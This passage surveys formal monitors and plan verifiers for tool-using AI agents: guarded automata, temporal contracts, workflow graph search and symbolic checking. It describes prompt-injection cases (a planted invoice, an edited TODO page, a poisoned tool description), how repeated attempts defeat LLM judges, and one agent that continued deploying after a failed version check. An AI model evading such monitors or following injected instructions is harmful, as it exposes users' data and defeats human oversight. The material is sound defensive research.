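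The tests can raise false alarms because they consider every combination of register values, including ones that never occur. D'Antoni and colleagues describe an automaton that stores a non-zero multiple of 3 and then requires the same number to be a multiple of 5 between 0 and 10. Each condition has solutions, but no number satisfies both, so the automaton never takes the second transition and an overlap with it would be harmless. Working out which values can occur is harder. *Register automata with linear arithmetic* (2017) notes that adding registers to automata with rich guards in the obvious way makes such questions undecidable.

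Repairing a harmless overlap is usually simpler than arguing that it is harmless. If the code tests guards in order, an overlap can make the next state depend on the order of the rows. If the guards leave a gap, the convention for missing transitions determines whether the call runs. Anyone proving a property of the monitor has to rule out both problems or specify how the monitor handles them. Writing the last guard as "otherwise" and testing the others in a fixed order avoids both, though the policy author can still put the boundary in the wrong place.

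### Patterns of calls with stored results

Sapien, the policy engine of Tiffany and colleagues, uses regular expressions instead of transition tables with registers, which few people want to write by hand. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. A pattern can bind a completed call to a variable, so a later call's guard can refer to the earlier call's arguments and result. The guards are fixed values or short Python functions.

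For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying. It fixes the vendor as Acme and uses a Python function to compare the amount with the list. This rules out paying too early, paying another vendor and making up an amount. But the guard can't verify that the invoice is genuine, so an attacker who gets a false Acme invoice into the list can still influence the amount.

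Sapien translates the pattern into an automaton and keeps a set of configurations, each with a state and its own variable values. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor checks whether any configuration has a matching transition whose guard holds. If none does, it blocks the call and reports to the agent which guard failed. If the call runs, the monitor stores the result, advances every matching configuration and drops the others.

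The set is necessary because Sapien deliberately allows overlaps. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an Acme invoice and answer a question from Bob, and the policy permits one inbox search for each task. The agent searches for "Bob" and then for "Acme". The policy doesn't fix which search belongs to which task, so the monitor keeps both assignments. When the agent proposes to forward message 9, the guard finds the Acme invoice under only one assignment, and the monitor discards the other. The reply to Bob must then match the remaining results.

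Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, Sapien permits the agent to fetch that page and leaves a hole in the policy for the rest. After the agent fetches the page, a language model writes a policy for the tasks on it, and Sapien inserts that policy into the hole. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore change what the agent may do.

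The earlier results for Sapien come from an analysis of its policies, not from counting how often models followed injected instructions. Tiffany and colleagues paired the 97 AgentDojo tasks with attacker goals to get 949 cases, and wrote another 212 cases for the 108 tasks in Toolathlon. They counted an attack as a failure if the policy forbade a tool it needed. They counted it as a success if the policy permitted the benchmark's own attack sequence, or if a second agent that could read the policy found a permitted way to reach the attacker's goal. They decided the remaining cases by hand.

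Lists of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each task, ruled out 83–87% of the AgentDojo attacks on their own. Sapien's conditions on order and data added 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. These conditions mattered more on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs.

With guards, agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Some of these failures occurred because it is hard to write a guard before seeing the data. One guard required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as written in the user's request, but the database stored "London Luxury". Other guards were too loose. One policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. Another contained a misspelled parameter name, which left the real parameter unconstrained. Checking the policy against the tool's documentation would have caught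 the misspelling.

Checking ordinary guards took less than a millisecond per step. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, so Sapien makes more sense for long tasks than for short ones.

### Rules that connect two calls

*VIGIL* states each rule separately instead of describing the whole permitted sequence. Its main example is an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. One tool estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The rule says that the agent must validate an estimate before using it. In the system's notation, with `prec` for "precedence", this is roughly

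$$\text{prec}(\text{use} \wedge \text{transform} = x,\ \ \text{validate} \wedge \text{target} = x).$$

The shared variable $x$ requires both calls to concern the same estimate. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but not the estimate behind it. A rule that required only some earlier validation could accept a check of the wrong file.

The monitor checks a proposed call by adding it to the trace and turning the trace into a list of facts, including the order of the calls, their arguments and part of their output. An SMT solver then checks whether these facts are consistent with each rule. If they aren't, the solver returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts, which identifies the offending call so that the runtime can refuse it. This check covers one concrete trace, while the overlap and gap tests consider all possible data.

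The email rule shows what a precedence rule can miss. "Before any outside message to $x$, a person approved $x$" blocks the message to the stranger, but one approval of the caterer then covers any number of messages, including messages sent after the agent has read new mail. *VIGIL* has another form, which forbids one event after a trigger until a third event intervenes. With it, the author can require some approval after each reading of mail and between any two outside messages. But even these three rules together permit the following trace:

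$$\text{approve}(\text{caterer}),\ \text{send}(\text{caterer}),\ \text{approve}(\text{florist}),\ \text{send}(\text{caterer}).$$

At the second message to the caterer, the approval for the caterer is old and the fresh approval is for the florist. The guarded automaton rejects the message because $x$ contains the florist.

The main evaluation used 152 recorded agent runs from SkillsBench and Skill-Inject, of which the researchers labeled 72 as violations and 80 as benign. *VIGIL* found 69 of the violations (95.8%) and wrongly flagged 8 benign runs (10%). A language model that read the whole trace found 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, which judge the proposed call, found 34 and 40 respectively. When the researchers removed the step that extracts arguments from commands and scripts, VIGIL's detection rate fell to 63.9%, so most of its advantage seems to depend on data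 conditions.

The way the researchers chose the runs probably helped the monitor. They kept a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded unclear cases. A monitor that reads traces should do well on such a set. On AgentDojo, where a single call often reveals the violation, the language model judge did almost as well as the monitor.

The remaining errors come mainly from actions hidden inside scripts and from mistakes in translating rules. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two actions, but the trace recorded the whole script as a single call. In one false alarm, the language model that translates written rules into formal ones dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes. The solver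 applied the mistranslated rule correctly, so the monitor flagged a change to a single event.

The researchers also monitored 216 runs with published skill bundles, which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. They confirmed 34 violations among 44 alerts. One bundle, from the software company Databricks, required agents to stop if the company's command-line tool was older than version 0.292. In one run, the version check did not return 0.292 or later, but the agent continued with deployment commands. An order rule that required only that the agent run the check first would have allowed this, so the guard has to inspect the check's result.

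### Temporal contracts over data

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write policies in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to true-or-false statements. Their system, ContrAgent, has a contract for refunds that requires an approval first and limits each refund to $42. One can write it as

$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{approve})\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{amount} \leq 42),$$

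where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". The first part forbids refunds until an approval occurs and also requires that one does occur eventually. The monitor can check that last requirement only at the end of the session. The contract puts no limit on the number of refunds after the approval, so the agent could issue a hundred refunds of $42 unless the author also limits the count.

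ContrAgent keeps data outside the automaton. For each event, ordinary code evaluates conditions such as "this is a refund" and "the amount is at most 42", and the automaton reads only the resulting true and false values. If an approved agent proposes a refund of $50, the first condition is true and the second is false, so the contract fails and the monitor blocks the call. Counters and stored values also stay outside, which keeps the automaton finite. The email rule fits this design because the monitor can store the approved recipient under a name, and a condition can compare that recipient with the recipient of the next message.

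A contract can also include an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that the refund authorization service supplies valid information. This lets the monitor distinguish a mistake by the agent from a failure elsewhere. ContrAgent also uses solvers to look for contracts that can't all be satisfied at once. Whoever writes the contracts supplies the arithmetic connections between conditions, for instance that a count can't be both at most 5 and above 7. This search could reveal a conflict like the one between the privacy and notification rules in the calendar example.

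Xiao and colleagues ran live tests on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer service agents must follow written procedures. They ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent or the monitor correctly blocked.

| Setup | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
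| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that define the benchmark's correct answers, so the test gives little evidence of how well ContrAgent would work at companies whose procedures are vague or incomplete. The contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe recorded runs from the same benchmark. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover.

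A separate test replayed AgentDojo attacks on 22 models. The contracts blocked actions whose target came from a tool's output, unless the user had named the target or the task legitimately involved it. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The researchers used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which targets were legitimate, and a real deployment wouldn't have those. A version that learned from the recorded attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks.

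The 5.3% measures something different from the 5–7% of AgentDojo attacks that Sapien's policies permit. Most attacks in the replay had failed without a monitor, and almost a third of those that had succeeded still succeeded with one. Sapien's figure is the success rate for an agent that carries out every attack the policy allows.

### Guards that a language model answers

Code can't reliably check some conditions. If a user asks the agent to summarize a file and email the summary to Alice, ordinary guards can check the file name and Alice's address, but not whether the email faithfully summarizes the file. Sapien lets a guard send a language model a yes-or-no question. The model receives only the file and the proposed email, so an attacker has fewer places to inject instructions than in the full trace. An injection in the file can still change the model's answer.

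The automaton remains exact in the sense that each answer leads to a definite next state. The guarantee becomes conditional: the monitor enforces "send only faithful summaries" if the model answers correctly, and otherwise it enforces "send only emails that the model accepts". Ray describes the difference with two error rates. Let $\pi$ be 1 if a call really violates the condition and $\hat\pi$ be 1 if the judge reports a violation. Then

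$$\alpha = P(\hat\pi = 1 \mid \pi = 0), \qquad \beta = P(\hat\pi = 0 \mid \pi = 1)$$

are the rates of false alarms and misses. Exact enforcement requires both to be zero. A stricter threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, and for any given information there is a best possible trade-off that no combination of rules can beat. This result assumes that blocking a call doesn't change what the agent proposes next.

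Even a low miss rate gives weak protection against repeated attempts. If a judge misses 5% of harmful messages and the misses are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers can do better by looking for wording that the judge accepts. Ray makes the related point that a threshold that works on ordinary data may fail once an attacker can alter the text the judge reads.

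Tiffany and colleagues limit the damage by using the model's answer only as an additional condition. If an attacker fools the judge in the summary example, the agent can send Alice a misleading email, but it can't write to anyone else. Their security analysis assumes every model-judged guard returns yes, so the results don't depend on the judge. Under this assumption, about four fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depend on the meaning of text, which ordinary guards can't check.

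This protection disappears if a model's answer can loosen a rule. If a company skips human approval whenever a model judge decides that a message contains nothing confidential, a single wrong answer can release a confidential message to any address. Using the judge only after approval is safer but gives up most of the convenience. False alarms are also a problem. One of Sapien's judges blocked an update to a rent "standing order" because the banking system had stored it as a one-time payment.

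The overlap and gap tests still apply if the solver treats the model's answer as an unknown true-or-false value $b$. The guards $b$ and $\neg b$ then pass both tests. But the monitor has to query the model once and use the same answer for both guards. If it sends "Is this summary faithful?" and "Is this summary unfaithful?" as separate queries, the answers may both be yes or both be no, which creates at runtime the overlap or gap that the solver had ruled out.

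## Checking a workflow graph for a path to the error state

A monitor can refuse a call only when the agent proposes it, so in the inbox attack the monitor acts after the agent has read the private mail. Meijer therefore wants software to check a whole plan before any of it runs.

In Meijer's design, the model answers a request with a workflow, which is a list of steps in a restricted format. Each step has a tool, arguments and a next step. The agent executes the workflow only after a verifier has checked it against the policy. The model writes the workflow before the agent fetches any mail, so an instruction hidden in a message can't add a step, though one hidden elsewhere can. In Meijer's example, the description of a mail tool includes an instruction to also send summaries to an outside address. The model may add that step to the workflow, but the verifier finds it and the workflow never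 starts.

Checking the workflow before it runs has limited benefit for the email rule alone, because the monitor also prevents the leak and a workflow that passes the check reads the same private mail. Checking first matters more when a half-finished run does damage. For example, if an agent cancels a flight and the monitor then blocks the replacement booking, the traveller has no flight.

Meijer accepts that some conditions can only be checked at run time. Java, for example, verifies a program's types before running it but checks array indexes at each access, because their values aren't available earlier. Similarly, checking the email workflow before it runs can establish that an approval comes before every outside message. But if the recipient's address comes from a message the agent hasn't read yet, the monitor still has to compare it with the approved address.

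The same check works on workflows that developers write. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a shift in production systems from open-ended agent loops to explicit graphs. The nodes of these graphs are calls to tools or models, and the edges are the permitted transitions. The graph is fixed before the agent runs, so a program can search it for a path that breaks the policy.

### Searching pairs of steps and states

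The search can't look at workflow steps alone, because whether `send_external` breaks the email rule depends on what came before it. It therefore works on pairs $(v, q)$, where $v$ is the step the workflow has just executed and $q$ is the automaton's state after that step. The graph of these pairs is the product. If the workflow has an edge from $v$ to $w$, then the product has an edge

$$(v, q) \rightarrow (w,\ \delta(q, \text{event}(w))).$$

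Steps without an event, such as the start and end of the workflow, leave the automaton's state unchanged. A breadth-first search, which explores all shorter paths before longer ones, then looks for a pair whose state is Error:

```
first = (start, Clean)
parent = {first: none}
queue = [first]

while queue is not empty:
    (step, state) = remove the first pair from queue
    if state is Error:
        return the path from first to (step, state), using parent
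    for each next_step after step in the workflow:
        pair = (next_step, delta(state, event(next_step)))
        if pair is not in parent:
            parent[pair] = (step, state)
            add pair to the end of queue

return "no path to Error"
```

The `parent` table records how the search first reached each pair. If the search reaches Error, following the table backwards gives a witness path, a sequence of steps that breaks the policy. Because the search is breadth-first, no shorter witness exists.

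Take a workflow with the five steps `start`, `read_mail`, `approve`, `send_external` and `end`. The step `approve` finishes only if a person says yes. With the four states of the plain email automaton, there are $5 \times 4 = 20$ possible pairs. The steps follow each other in the order listed, but the developer has also left in an edge from `read_mail` straight to `send_external`, perhaps from an early test. The search starts at (`start`, Clean) and moves to (`read_mail`, Sensitive). From there it adds (`approve`, Approved) and (`send_external`, Error), and returns this witness:

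$$(\text{start}, \text{Clean}) \rightarrow (\text{read\_mail}, \text{Sensitive}) \rightarrow (\text{send\_external}, \text{Error})$$

If the developer removes the extra edge, the search reaches only five of the twenty pairs:

$$(\text{start}, \text{Clean}) \rightarrow (\text{read\_mail}, \text{Sensitive}) \rightarrow (\text{approve}, \text{Approved}) \rightarrow (\text{send\_external}, \text{Sensitive}) \rightarrow (\text{end}, \text{Sensitive})$$

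None of them contains Error, so there is no witness and the graph is safe.

Now suppose the agent should write to several people, and the developer adds a loop from `send_external` back to itself. The first message uses up the approval, so the second one breaks the rule:

$$\begin{aligned}(\text{start}, \text{Clean}) &\rightarrow (\text{read\_mail}, \text{Sensitive}) \rightarrow (\text{approve}, \text{Approved})\\ &\rightarrow (\text{send\_external}, \text{Sensitive}) \rightarrow (\text{send\_external}, \text{Error})\end{aligned}$$

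A search that marked each workflow step as visited would miss this path, because it would never return to `send_external`. The search on pairs does return, because the automaton is in a different state the second time. The developer can fix the workflow by routing the loop back to `approve` instead. The search then reaches (`approve`, Approved), which it has already visited, and stops. By then it has checked five pairs, which cover any number of passes through the loop.

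The search visits each pair at most once and follows each workflow edge at most once per automaton state. With $|V|$ steps, $|E|$ edges and $|Q|$ states, it therefore takes time at most proportional to $(|V| + |E|) \cdot |Q|$.

As with the monitor, several policies don't need one combined automaton, because the developer can run a separate search for each.

### Agentproof

Xavier and colleagues built Agentproof (March 2026) to run this search on workflows as developers write them. Older model checkers, such as SPIN, can do the same search, but someone first has to translate the workflow into the checker's own language, which took about 60 lines for an eight-step email workflow. Agentproof extracts the graph automatically from workflows written with any of four libraries for building agents.

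The frameworks describe workflows differently. LangGraph has explicit steps and edges. CrewAI has a list of tasks, whose order depends on a setting. In AutoGen, agents take turns in a conversation, so the extractor builds a graph of who can speak after whom. Google ADK nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops, which the extractor flattens. In every case, the extractor produces a graph in which each step has a type, such as tool, model, router or human, and each edge is direct, conditional, parallel or a loop. Developers who use another framework can write the graph by hand.

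Agentproof first runs six structural checks, which don't need an automaton:

- The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
- Every step that the workflow can reach has a path to some exit.
- Every step except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router, a step that chooses between branches, is conditional.
- The graph contains a human step, if the policy requires one.
- Every tool step declares its tools.

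One test workflow sorts incoming mail, drafts replies and sends them. Its developer forgot to connect the draft step for normal mail to the send step, so urgent messages get a reply but normal ones stop silently at the draft. Agentproof returns the path to this dead end as a witness. A monitor would never raise an alarm, because an agent doesn't violate a safety property by stopping.

The human-step check is weak because a human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A stricter check removes all human steps and searches again. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path avoids human review. But this check also passes the workflow in which `send_external` loops back to itself, because every path to the first message goes through `approve`. Only the product search detects that the second message needs another approval.

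### Rules in seven forms

Policy authors write Agentproof's rules in a small language, and the tool translates each rule into an automaton:

| Form | Requirement | States |
|---|---|---|
| `G !a` | `a` never occurs | 2 |
| `a -> F b` | after `a`, `b` occurs before `a` recurs | 3 |
| `a U b` | `a` holds at every step until `b` occurs | 3 |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | after `a`, `b` occurs within `k` steps | k + 2 |
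| `a -> F b -> F c` | after `a`, `b` and then `c` occur before `a` recurs | 4 |
| `(A) AND (B)` | both rules hold | product of the two |
| `(A) OR (B)` | at least one rule holds | product of the two |

The chain in the fifth row can be longer, and a chain of $n$ events needs $n + 1$ states.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies to test the language, and it could express all of them. They point out that they also designed the language, so they were unlikely to think of policies it can't express. No form in the language refers to the past, which makes approvals awkward to express. Their rule for approving deployments is `deploy -> F approve`, which puts the approval after the deployment. The automaton they give for this form reaches the violation state only on a second deployment without an approval in between, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval satisfies the rule.

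An author can get closer to the email rule with a trick. If every step except an outside message carries a tag such as `harmless`, the rule

`(harmless U approve) AND (send_external -> F approve)`

requires an approval before the first outside message and another between any two. This also requires approval when the agent has read no mail, which some companies want anyway. But the rule permits `approve`, `read_mail`, `send_external`, although the new mail should have cancelled the approval. The product search has no such restriction. It needs only a transition table, so it can use the handwritten email automaton directly.

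### What the tests found

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each. Five had a structural defect: two had dead ends, one had an exit that the agents could never reach, one had a router with the wrong edges, and one had a tool step with no declared tools. Ten lacked a human step that the policy required. The team wrote the workflows itself and deliberately included known mistakes, so it doesn't present these rates (28% and 56%) as estimates of how common the problems are. Agentproof found all the structural defects the team had planted.

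The reported precision for this check is 0.75 with one false alarm, which implies that only three of the ten missing human steps are clear violations. For the other six, it is debatable whether a person needs to be involved.

The team also compared the product search with 180 random traces, ten per workflow. The search found every violation of the "forbidden" and "must follow" rules that appeared in the traces. It also found one that the traces had missed by chance, a draft email without a later human review. Because the graphs were so small and the violations so few, the comparison mostly confirms that the search works as intended.

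*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on real workflows. It collects 783 workflow bugs from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks. Its tool, APSIS, compares workflows with patterns of known bugs. APSIS found 36 new bugs in 21 open-source repositories, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all 36. One workflow returned a final revision without passing it to the reviewer, which is the kind of mistake an approval automaton should catch. Bug reports show that developers make such mistakes, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many workflows have none.

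About three quarters of the 783 bugs could not be found from the steps and edges alone. For example, two parallel steps may write to the same variable, and whether one result overwrites the other depends on a setting of that variable. On 135 of the buggy workflows, all of which had passed the frameworks' own checks, APSIS found half of the bugs with structural patterns and 84% after Chen and colleagues added information about how steps behave. Neither Agentproof's structural checks nor the email automaton would find most of these bugs, so a workflow that passes both can still fail in many other ways.

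Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Agentproof took 104.7 milliseconds to run only the structural checks on artificial graphs with 5,000 steps and 10,713 edges. The largest product that Xavier and colleagues explored had just 24 pairs. But a 5,000-step workflow with the email automaton would have at most 20,000 pairs, which is very few for a computer to search.

### What the guarantee assumes

By a lemma in Agentproof, if the product search finds no violation, then no trace of the workflow graph violates the rule. This holds because the search explores every automaton state that any path can produce at each step. A later section gives the general proof. The lemma covers the extracted graph, so it applies to the real agent only if the graph contains everything the agent can do.

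The proof also has a small gap. It applies a step's event to the automaton only when the search leaves that step, so it misses a forbidden call at a dead end, which has no outgoing edge. The separate check for dead ends would still flag the workflow, and the pseudocode above avoids the problem by applying each event when the search reaches its step.

Parallel branches are a more serious problem because the lemma assumes that a trace follows one edge at a time, while a framework can run two branches at once. Suppose a workflow splits after `start`, with `read_mail` on one branch and `send_external` on the other. Each branch satisfies the email rule by itself, but if the agent reads mail on the first branch before the second sends its message, the automaton reaches Error. The product therefore has to track the current step in every active branch and include every possible order of their events.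 Two branches with ten steps each can produce about a hundred combinations of steps.

An extraction error can make the result wrong. If the extractor misses an edge, the search can miss a violation, whereas an extra edge can cause only a false alarm. Xavier and colleagues ran 27 tests in which their extractors' graphs matched hand-labeled graphs in every step and edge. The tests used simplified stand-ins for framework code, so they don't show how well the extractors work across the variety of real projects.

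*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging comparison, in which three other extractors were run on the same 60 open-source projects. The median graph had 17 nodes with the paper's own tool, AgentFlow, 4 with Agent-Wiz and 2.5 with Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 of the projects. These node counts aren't fully comparable, because AgentFlow also records things like prompts and memory. But the extractors also disagreed about tools and similar capabilities. AgentFlow found 314 in total, Agent-Wiz 35 and Agentic Radar 54. Even if some of the 314 are mistakes, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar probably missed many tools, and a search of a graph can't find a violation that uses a tool missing from it.

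Labels can be wrong even when the steps and edges are right. For LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name. A step called `manager_signoff` would count as a model step and cause a false alarm. Worse, a step called `humanize_reply`, which only makes the text friendlier, could count as a human step. Xavier and colleagues plan to have Agentproof look for the markers LangGraph uses to pause for human input, which should be more reliable.

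A human step also has the same label whether the person agrees or refuses. If a check treats that label as `approve`, it will pass a workflow that continues to `send_external` after a refusal. The graph needs a separate branch for each answer, and only agreement should produce the event `approve`.

Some edges depend on values that the extractor can't determine, such as a step name that the program computes at run time. Chen and colleagues treat such edges as unsafe. A product search can do the equivalent by adding an edge to every step that the program might choose. The graph is then an over-approximation, which includes every real behaviour and possibly some that can't happen.

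The graph can also change after the check. According to *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), LangGraph lets developers restructure a workflow while it runs. The options are to forbid such changes or to repeat the search after each one. A repeated search has to start from the current step and automaton state. Suppose an agent has read mail and then switches to a workflow with only the steps `start`, `send_external` and `end`. A search from Clean finds no violation, but the session is in Sensitive, where the first message leads to Error.

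### Alarms about paths that can't happen

The product search ignores the conditions on branches, so it can report a path that the data rule out. Suppose a workflow reads mail and then tests whether the reply goes to an outside address. If it does, the workflow asks for approval, and otherwise it skips that step. Later, after drafting the reply, the workflow tests the same address again to choose between `send_external` and `send_internal`. In the graph, a path can skip approval at the first test and reach `send_external` at the second:

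$$\text{start} \rightarrow \text{read\_mail} \rightarrow \text{skip approval} \rightarrow \text{draft} \rightarrow \text{send\_external}$$

No run can follow this path unless the address changes between the tests. The search reports it all the same.

Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often these false alarms occur. Too many could lead developers to ignore the real alarms. A solver can rule out some impossible paths, as the next section explains. The developer can also test the address once and keep the two cases on separate branches until the end, which makes the connection visible in the graph and may make the workflow easier to read.

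The alarm deserves more attention if a model chooses the branch. A prompt may instruct the model to choose `send_external` only after an approval, but nothing in the program prevents another choice. Wang and colleagues therefore treat every choice the program permits as possible. An injected instruction might cause the choice that the developer considered absurd.

### Agents that can call any tool at any time

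Many agents have no fixed workflow. The model can call any tool on its list, in any order and any number of times. The workflow graph of such an agent has an edge from each tool to every tool, including itself. A person still has to give any approval, but the agent can propose an outside message without waiting for one.

The product search then finds every error state that some sequence of calls can reach. For the email rule, the witness is again `start`, `read_mail`, `send_external`. The search returns this path for both a well-trained agent and one that obeys every injected instruction, because they have the same graph. The check therefore gives no assurance about the agent, so the monitor has to prevent the violation at run time.

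Such an agent passes only if its tools can't produce a forbidden sequence, for example because it can't send outside mail. One could establish the same thing from a list of its permitted tools, without searching the product graph.

An agent can also choose its own steps in one part of its work and follow a fixed workflow in the rest. Suppose the model can read mail and write to colleagues in any order, but can reach `send_external` only by leaving this free part and passing through `approve`. The search treats the free part as a small graph in which each tool can follow the other. Once the agent has read mail, the automaton stays in Sensitive however often the model calls these two tools. The approval then moves the automaton to Approved, and a single outside message moves it back to Sensitive. The workflow passes the check, even though nobody can predict which calls the model will make in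 the free part. If the developer adds `send_external` to the free part, the search again finds a path to Error.

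## Checking plans whose branches depend on data

The product search needs a plain transition table, which the guarded email automaton doesn't have. From Approved, an outside message leads to Sensitive if its recipient $r$ equals the approved address $x$, and to Error otherwise. Nobody knows either value before the agent runs. A search that ignores data has to follow both transitions, so it reports an error for every plan that sends an outside message, including plans that always write to the approved address.

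In the following plan, a person approves an address and the model then drafts a reply:

```
read_mail()
p = approve()            # the address that a person approved
r, text = draft()        # recipient and text, written by the model
if r == p:
    send_external(r, text)
```

The test in the fourth line ensures that the agent writes only to `p`, but the search still finds a path to Error.

To remove this false alarm, the checker has to carry a formula along each path. The automaton stores the approved address in its register, so $x = p$ after the approval. On the branch that sends the message, $r = p$. For the transition to Error, the checker then asks a solver about

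$$x = p\ \wedge\ r = p\ \wedge\ r \neq x.$$

No addresses satisfy this formula, so no run can take that transition. The checker didn't have to try any particular address, so the result holds for all of them.

The formula $x = p \wedge r = p$ is a symbolic state, which describes all the values that the plan's variables and the automaton's registers can have at one point. The part $r = p$ comes from the branch the plan took. A path condition is the conjunction of all such branch conditions along a path. The search now tracks a workflow step, an automaton state and a symbolic state together, and it follows a transition only if some values satisfy both the symbolic state and the guard.

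If the developer deletes the test, the checker's only constraint is $x = p$. The solver can then satisfy $r \neq x$, for example with the caterer's address for $p$ and a stranger's for $r$. The resulting alarm is justified because the model may have taken the recipient from an injected instruction. A plan that sends the message directly to `p` needs no test.

Path conditions also remove the false alarm about the workflow that tests twice whether a reply goes outside the company. The path that skips approval would require the same address to be internal at the first test and external at the second, which is impossible.

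The formula has to distinguish old values from new ones. Suppose a person approves address $p_1$ and then address $p_2$. If the checker wrote $x = p_1 \wedge x = p_2$, the formula would force the two addresses to be equal and could hide a violation. The checker therefore renames the variable for the old value and writes $x' = p_1 \wedge x = p_2$. The solver can now find two different addresses for which a message to $p_1$ leads to Error.

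### Plans as guarded transition systems

*Soteria*, by Mike He and colleagues at Princeton and the data company Snowflake, uses symbolic states to check plans that a language model writes in a small Python-like language. Each plan defines a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task. Each edge has at most one action, usually a tool call, and may have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. A plan ends in an accepting state if the agent has finished the task, or in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

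Every tool has a contract with a precondition on its arguments and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. The policy is a set of logical formulas about the trace. One rule is that before an airline agent cancels a reservation, it must call a tool that confirms the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip.

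Here is a plan for cancelling a reservation:

| Plan state | What the plan has established | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | the reservation number is valid | fetch the reservation |
| CHECK_AGE | the lookup's postcondition also holds | calculate the hours since booking |
| CHECK_RULES | the calculation's postcondition also holds | branch on `hrs <= 24` |
| DO_CANCEL | also, `hrs <= 24` | cancel the reservation and finish |
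| NOT_PERMITTED | also, `hrs > 24` | stop without cancelling |

The middle column describes the symbolic states. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be the symbolic state at plan state $s$. For an edge from $s$ to $s'$ with guard $g$, Soteria computes

$$\Sigma_{s \to s'}(s') = \delta(\Sigma(s) \wedge g),$$

where $\delta$ adds the effect of the edge's action. An assignment $v = e$ adds the equation $v' = e$, in which $v'$ is the new value. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition for these arguments and this result. If several edges lead to $s'$, Soteria joins their formulas with "or".

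The edge from CHECK_RULES to DO_CANCEL has the guard `hrs <= 24` and no action. With $Q$ for the postconditions of the two earlier calls, this gives

$$\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL}) = Q_{\text{lookup}} \wedge Q_{\text{hours}} \wedge \text{hrs} \leq 24.$$

The checker never contacts the airline's database, so it has no information about a tool's result beyond the contract.

### The checks before a plan runs

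Soteria first checks that every tool call satisfies its precondition. For a call to tool $a$ with arguments $\vec v$, the formula is

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(\vec v).$$

For example, the symbolic state at DO_CANCEL must imply the cancellation tool's precondition.

Next, Soteria checks that the plan can't get stuck. The guards that leave a state must cover every value that can occur there:

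$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n).$$

This is the gap test for guards, but it checks only values that the symbolic state permits, so it raises fewer false alarms. CHECK_RULES passes because the number of hours is either at most 24 or above 24.

Soteria's progress check also includes a "reachability" check, which requires $\Sigma(s)$ to have a solution for every state that isn't terminal. The name is confusing because a solution is the desired outcome here, whereas in a search for a path to Error it means that the plan may break the policy. Soteria checks for a solution because a plan state that no run can reach is probably a mistake. A plan can therefore pass this check and still violate the policy. The check also depends on how strict the tools' contracts are. If a tool's postcondition allows any result, later plan states pass almost automatically.

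The cancellation plan never checks whether the passenger has flown. To detect such omissions, Soteria adds a log to the symbolic state, which records the step number, arguments and result of each call that a rule mentions. The log replaces the state and registers of a security automaton. At every terminal state, Soteria checks the following formula, where $i$ ranges over cancellations and $j$ over flown-status checks:

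$$\forall i\ \exists j:\ \text{step}_j < \text{step}_i\ \wedge\ \text{id}_j = \text{id}_i\ \wedge\ \text{result}_j = \text{true}.$$

On the path through DO_CANCEL, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so no suitable $j$ exists. The program verifier Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. The model then receives a description of the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

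The repaired plan must call the flown-status tool and cancel only if the result is true. The call alone isn't enough, because the tool may return false. Branching on the result adds "result = true" to the path condition at DO_CANCEL, which the rule requires.

Some rules require a value to come from an earlier call, such as a refund amount that must derive from the reservation. Soteria records which tools contributed to each variable, but it doesn't distinguish between calls to the same tool. Suppose a plan looks up two reservations, one for $80 and one for $900, and refunds the first using the price of the second. The amount comes from the lookup tool, and the agent did look up the first reservation, so the plan satisfies the rule as Soteria encodes it. A rule that compared the refund with the price in the matching lookup would catch the mistake.

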